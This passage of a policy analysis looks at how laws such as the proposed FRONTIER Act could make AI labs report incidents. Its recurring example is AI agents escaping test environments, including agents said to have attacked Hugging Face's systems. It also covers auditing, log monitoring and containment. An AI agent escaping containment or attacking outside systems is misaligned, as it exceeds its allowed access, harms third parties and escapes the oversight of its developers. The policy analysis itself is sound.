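| Duty and heavy fines, no checks | $15m | 2% | $100m | $2m | Stays silent |
| Protected report and audits | $5m | 25% | $100m | $25m | Reports |

The auditors matter more than the waiver. With audits but no waiver, reporting would cost $15 million, still less than staying silent. With a waiver but no audits, silence would cost only $2 million, so the managers would keep quiet. The waiver does help the auditors, because they then need a better than 5% chance of finding the escape, rather than better than 15%, to make reporting less expensive than silence.

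These figures are invented, and managers also care about their reputations and consciences. Anthropic searched its own records in July 2026 and disclosed three break-ins, which this calculation would not have predicted. But a reporting law also has to work for less scrupulous labs.

### Which events a lab must report

The most detailed proposal for an American reporting duty is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. Erin Houchin, another sponsor, said the breach was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to a press release from Trahan's office.

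The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by the Democrat Mark Warner, would rely on voluntary reports to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the American testing centre.

| | FRONTIER Act | Secure A.I. Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporting** | Compulsory, within 72 hours | Voluntary |
| **A harmless escape** | Probably covered, as "loss of control" | Covered if it "materially increases" the risk of harm |
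| **Who receives reports** | A new under secretary of commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | NIST |
| **What becomes public** | Yearly totals without names | A database without names, unless those affected agree |
| **Outside checks** | Annual audits, and licensed verifiers for the largest labs | National Security Agency access to models 21 days before release |
| **Fines** | Up to $1 million a day for failing to report | At least $100,000 a day for withholding that access |

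Neither bill is close to becoming law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees. That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

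The FRONTIER Act would cover more near misses than California's law, which generally requires death or injury before a loss of control is reportable. Under the bill, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is reportable even if nobody gets hurt. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a lab's lawyers could argue that an agent that stopped by itself was never out of control. Congress could settle this by listing escapes from test environments as reportable events.

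The duty also covers unreleased models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers would have to send officials summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the law would not cover dangerous models if labs learn to train them with less computing power.

A reporting duty can also be too broad. Wei and Heim divide the path to an accident into four stages, which are hazard, situation, near miss and harm. A badly configured firewall is a hazard, and running an agent behind it creates a dangerous situation. If the agent escapes without hurting anyone, that is a near miss, and if it hacks someone, that is harm. A law that made labs report every hazard would send an agency more reports of faults like this than it could handle. Voluntary reporting suits hazards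 better, and Warner's bill would let anyone report a confirmed or suspected incident. But the calculations above suggest that a voluntary channel would receive few reports of serious failures that only the lab knows about.

In an article for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena propose that labs report what would most change officials' understanding of the risks. They suggest unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would also let regulators revise the list as surprising events become familiar. Their test would cover a harmless escape by a model, but it leaves labs more room for judgement than a fixed list, so a lab could say in good faith that it had expected the event.

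#### What the report contains

A lab could comply with the FRONTIER Act while telling officials very little about an incident. Its report would need to give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved a model in internal use. The under secretary could ask for more by regulation, but the section on incident reports includes no power to demand documents. The bill's ban on knowingly misleading statements applies only to the reports that labs publish with new models. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but a lab could still leave out awkward facts.

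Arnold and Llerena say officials would need to know how hard it was for the agents to get out of the test environment, what instructions they had, and whether earlier incidents had warned the lab. Their list draws partly on questions from the AI researcher Stephen Casper. Earlier incidents had warned OpenAI, but the public learned this only weeks later. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have investigative powers to find this out. They would also let a lab that is still dealing with an incident send a short notice first and a full report later.

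#### Labs that don't look

Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when the lab "learns facts" that give it reason to believe an incident has happened, so they never begin for a lab that doesn't read its logs. In the example, such a lab has hidden nothing, so it pays $15 million instead of $100 million if the auditors find the escape. With a 25% chance of discovery, it pays $3.75 million on average, less than the $5 million it would pay if it found and reported the escape.

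The FAA's rule for pilots avoids this by counting the reporting deadline from the date the pilot knew or should have known about a violation. Another remedy is to fine labs that fail to monitor their agents. In the example, an extra fine of more than $5 million would make monitoring cheaper than not monitoring. Arnold and Llerena raise the same problem with risk assessments. If a lab must report only what its assessments find, and no law sets a minimum standard for them, the lab has a reason to do them badly or not at all.

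### Auditors who make silence risky

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside check. A developer that spends at least $1 billion on AI over three years and has more than $50 million in revenue would hire an auditor every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

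A verifier would report at least every six months and cover models in internal use. It could demand access to records, staff and systems. It would send each report to the lab and the department at the same time, so the lab couldn't soften it first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

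The lab would still choose and pay its verifier, which creates the same temptation as in the White House accord. To counter this, the bill requires the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the lab did not make. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems in writing, though they may also list every conceivable worry to protect themselves. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) notes that verifiers would have broad immunity from lawsuits, which would let them criticise a lab more freely but would also protect careless verifiers.

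Nobody knows how likely an auditor would be to find a harmless escape. Suppose the lab ran a million test sessions and the escape left traces in 50 of them. An auditor who read a random 1% of the sessions would have a 39% chance of opening at least one of the 50. If the escape left traces in only three sessions, the chance would be 3%. Software can search every session, but it can also miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search did. And no auditor can find what the lab didn't record, so the law should also require labs to keep their logs.

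Public databases can't replace audits. The AI Incident Database and similar projects collect reports from the public and the press, but Wei and Heim find that these reports often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. In eight of the nine industries they studied, companies, workers or officials also report through other systems.

Reports from different sources can help check each other. In the American records of aircraft hitting wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also reported. When an AI agent uses the internet, the website it visits or the company that hosts the lab's servers might provide a second account of what it did.

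### Employees who could speak

Staff usually know about an escape before any auditor does. If 20 people know and each has a 1% chance of telling officials, the chance that at least one of them does is 18%. In the example, that is enough to make reporting cheaper than silence, even without a waiver. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 2%, the total would be 33%. (This assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues who talk to each other often don't.)

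Managers could respond by telling fewer people. If only five employees knew, the chance that at least one of them spoke would be under 10%, even if each had a 2% chance of speaking. That would be enough to keep the lab's reports honest only with a waiver, so protecting employees works better if the lab can also expect lenient treatment.

The Southwest case shows that insiders can catch a great deal and can suffer for reporting it. One of the two FAA inspectors who exposed the case lost his oversight duties for five months after an unsubstantiated anonymous complaint, so people can also misuse confidential channels.

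California's transparency act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The engineer who found the escape might not be protected, since she may not work on safety, and a harmless escape may not count as the substantial danger the law covers.

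The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect more people and more kinds of report. It would cover warnings about a substantial and specific danger to the public even if the company has broken no law, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay. But the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but most employees of the American labs work outside Europe.

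None of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections protects employees, although the bill grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft with a title on whistleblowers. The engineer could report the escape herself through the bill's confidential channel, which is open to the public, but nothing in the bill would stop the lab from firing her for it.

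The bill might even weaken the protection she has. It would stop states from imposing their own rules on incident reporting by AI developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says California's act is one of the bill's targets. A court might have to decide whether the act's protections for employees survive.

### How much to forgive

A safe harbour would reduce or waive the fine for a failure that a lab reports. The FRONTIER Act's section on incident reports does not include one. The bill also requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, so a lab that reports an escape may be admitting that it broke its framework, for which the fine is also up to $1 million a day.

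Experience with pilots and polluters supports a safe harbour that covers honest failures and excludes recklessness and concealment. In the example, a lab that had set up its test environment carefully and reported the escape within 72 hours would qualify. A lab that had ignored a similar escape the month before or altered its logs would not.

Recklessness is harder to judge in AI than in flying. Regulators can compare a pilot's conduct with that of thousands of others with the same training, but labs have no agreed standard for containing an agent. Until they do, a lab's lawyers can't be sure what reported conduct officials would forgive, so officials should publish examples.

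A safe harbour can also fail if officials take a firm's word that it has fixed the problem, as happened at Southwest. Officials should make the waiver final only after an auditor has confirmed the repair. The FAA denies pilots the waiver for five years after a violation, and a similar limit could stop a lab from filing reports instead of improving its containment.

#### Forgiveness and deterrence

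Forgiving failures weakens the incentive to prevent them. Suppose the lab could spend $3 million on a better test environment that would cut the yearly chance of an escape from 40% to 10%. If a reported escape costs the lab $15 million, the improvement saves $4.5 million a year on average, so it pays for itself. If a waiver cuts that cost to $5 million, the improvement saves only $1.5 million a year, and a lab that cares only about money won't buy it.

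A smaller discount avoids this. If the fine for a reported failure falls from $10 million to $6 million, an escape costs the lab $11 million and the improvement saves it $3.3 million, so the lab builds the better environment. It also reports any escape that still happens, because hiding it would cost $25 million when auditors have a 25% chance of finding out.

However, the smaller discount makes the lab less willing to search its logs, so the extra fine for failing to monitor would now have to exceed $29 million instead of $5 million to persuade it. A government can't increase prevention, searching and reporting all at once just by adjusting the discount. It also needs auditors who can tell whether a lab is monitoring its agents, and the better they are, the smaller the discount it has to offer.

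The government should not cancel a lab's debts to people its agents have harmed, whatever else it forgives. The EPA's policy requires companies to repair the damage, and a lab whose agent breaks into another company's systems should also pay for the clean-up.

### Who receives the report and who can read it

NASA's system works partly because pilots send their reports to an agency that can't punish them. Neither bill would give labs an equivalent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the reports would go to an under secretary of commerce, whose boss, the secretary of commerce, could order a model off the market. State attorneys general who opted in would also receive the reports and could sue the lab for penalties under the same section. Warner's bill comes closer because NIST can't fine anyone, but NIST belongs to the same department that took Fable 5 off the market.

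Wei and Heim think that governments may need separate systems for learning and for accountability. They mention combining a voluntary channel like the FAA's with a public complaints system that can lead to audits. But separate systems have to pass information to each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs three reporting systems, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors, and a fault in one kind of facility may matter to another.

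A lab might accept a single recipient if the law barred officials from using its report as evidence against it. Officials could still punish the lab on evidence that auditors or inspectors found independently. The FAA already treats most reports that pilots send to NASA this way. But investigators could use a report to decide where to look, and a lab would find it hard to establish whether they had.

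Separation also slows the response to an emergency. NASA can warn an airport but can't make it act, and a monthly meeting is too slow when a model is still attacking other systems. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring developers to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An exception like this has to be narrow and clear, or labs will assume that any report may end up with a prosecutor.

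#### Secrecy and the public

Confidentiality protects a lab from lawsuits, bad publicity and rivals learning how its systems work. In the example, these harms make up part of the $5 million that reporting costs even after a waiver. Warner's bill offers strong protection by exempting reports from federal and state public-records laws and preserving any legal privilege or trade-secret protection for documents a lab shares. The FRONTIER Act's section on incident reports directs officials to limit access to staff who need it, and according to PolicyRisk another provision exempts verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act.

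But confidentiality would also have kept important facts about the summer's break-ins from the public, including why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena add that academics, rival labs' employees and online sceptics asked many of the most useful questions about the breach. None of them could have asked them if OpenAI had only filed a confidential report.

Removing names from incident reports works poorly when there are so few labs. From 2028, the FRONTIER Act would give Congress and the president yearly totals of reported incidents. Researchers could not learn from a total how an agent had left its test environment, but a fuller account might let them guess which lab was involved. Warner's database would have the same problem, and his bill would require NIST to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. The consultation should prevent errors,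 but the bill sets no deadline for it, so a developer could use it to delay publication.

A better compromise would give different readers access at different times:

- Anyone whose systems the agent had entered would hear immediately.
- Other labs would get a technical warning as soon as it was safe to send one.
- A congressional committee or government auditor could read the full report, to check that officials had acted on it.
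- The public would get an account once the lab had fixed the weakness, or after a fixed period if it had not.

The government could leave a lab's name out of its public account of an incident if the lab reported promptly, and name labs that hid incidents. The public would then know less about careful labs that report often than about careless ones that get caught, which would make it harder for a hospital, for example, to decide whose model to buy. Officials could reduce this problem by naming any lab that had several similar incidents in a year.

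Information can also fail to reach the officials who need it. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict what agencies may share about labs' internal use of models, although the federal government is best placed to act on threats to national security. They note that the EU AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries under agreements. A similar arrangement would help American officials learn about incidents that a lab had reported only in Brussels.

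### What officials can do with a report

Managers are more likely to report an escape if they know how officials will respond. Anthropic had no published rule to consult in June 2026, when export controls took two of its models off the market within a day. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce use emergency powers only after finding that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The lab would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

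The bill sets the same threshold for a catastrophic risk as the state laws, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A harmless escape would rarely meet that threshold, so the managers could be fairly confident that they would not lose the model by reporting it. An official could still argue that an agent that has escaped once might escape again and do more harm, but would have to put the argument in writing and defend it.

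The bill offers less for moderately serious problems. Officials would also need milder measures, such as written questions, deadlines for repairs, and limits on a single model capability. Warner's bill contains one such measure. A developer that released a model without giving the National Security Agency access would have seven days to withdraw it and provide access before the government could go to court.

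Published steps help only if officials take them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had many formal measures available but delayed using them for years. A law could move an overdue repair to the next step automatically, unless an official signed an extension that outside auditors could read. This would make delays visible, but it could also penalise a lab for a repair that was harder than anyone expected.

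#### Punishment by other means

A fair escalation rule is of limited use if officials can punish a lab in other ways. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency powers the only way for any part of the federal government to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still cite other grounds, as the Pentagon did when it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under purchasing laws.

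A stronger law could bar agencies from using a lab's incident report in decisions about contracts or export controls, except in an emergency. It could also require any agency that restricts a lab soon after a report to state its reasons and show that it had evidence from another source. The case for such a rule rests mostly on Anthropic's experience, which did not begin with an incident report, so we don't know how often officials would misuse such a report.

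The rule would have a drawback, because a military commander has good reason to want to know that a lab's agents have been escaping, and nobody should have to buy a product without knowing its faults. The Pentagon could get much of that information by testing models itself and by requiring its suppliers, under their contracts, to disclose faults. A supplier that disclosed a fault would know in advance that the Pentagon might cancel the contract.

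Motives are also hard to prove, and courts are slow. Judge Lin's main ruling for Anthropic came six months after the government's ban. A smaller lab might not survive that long without its government customers, even if it won in the end.
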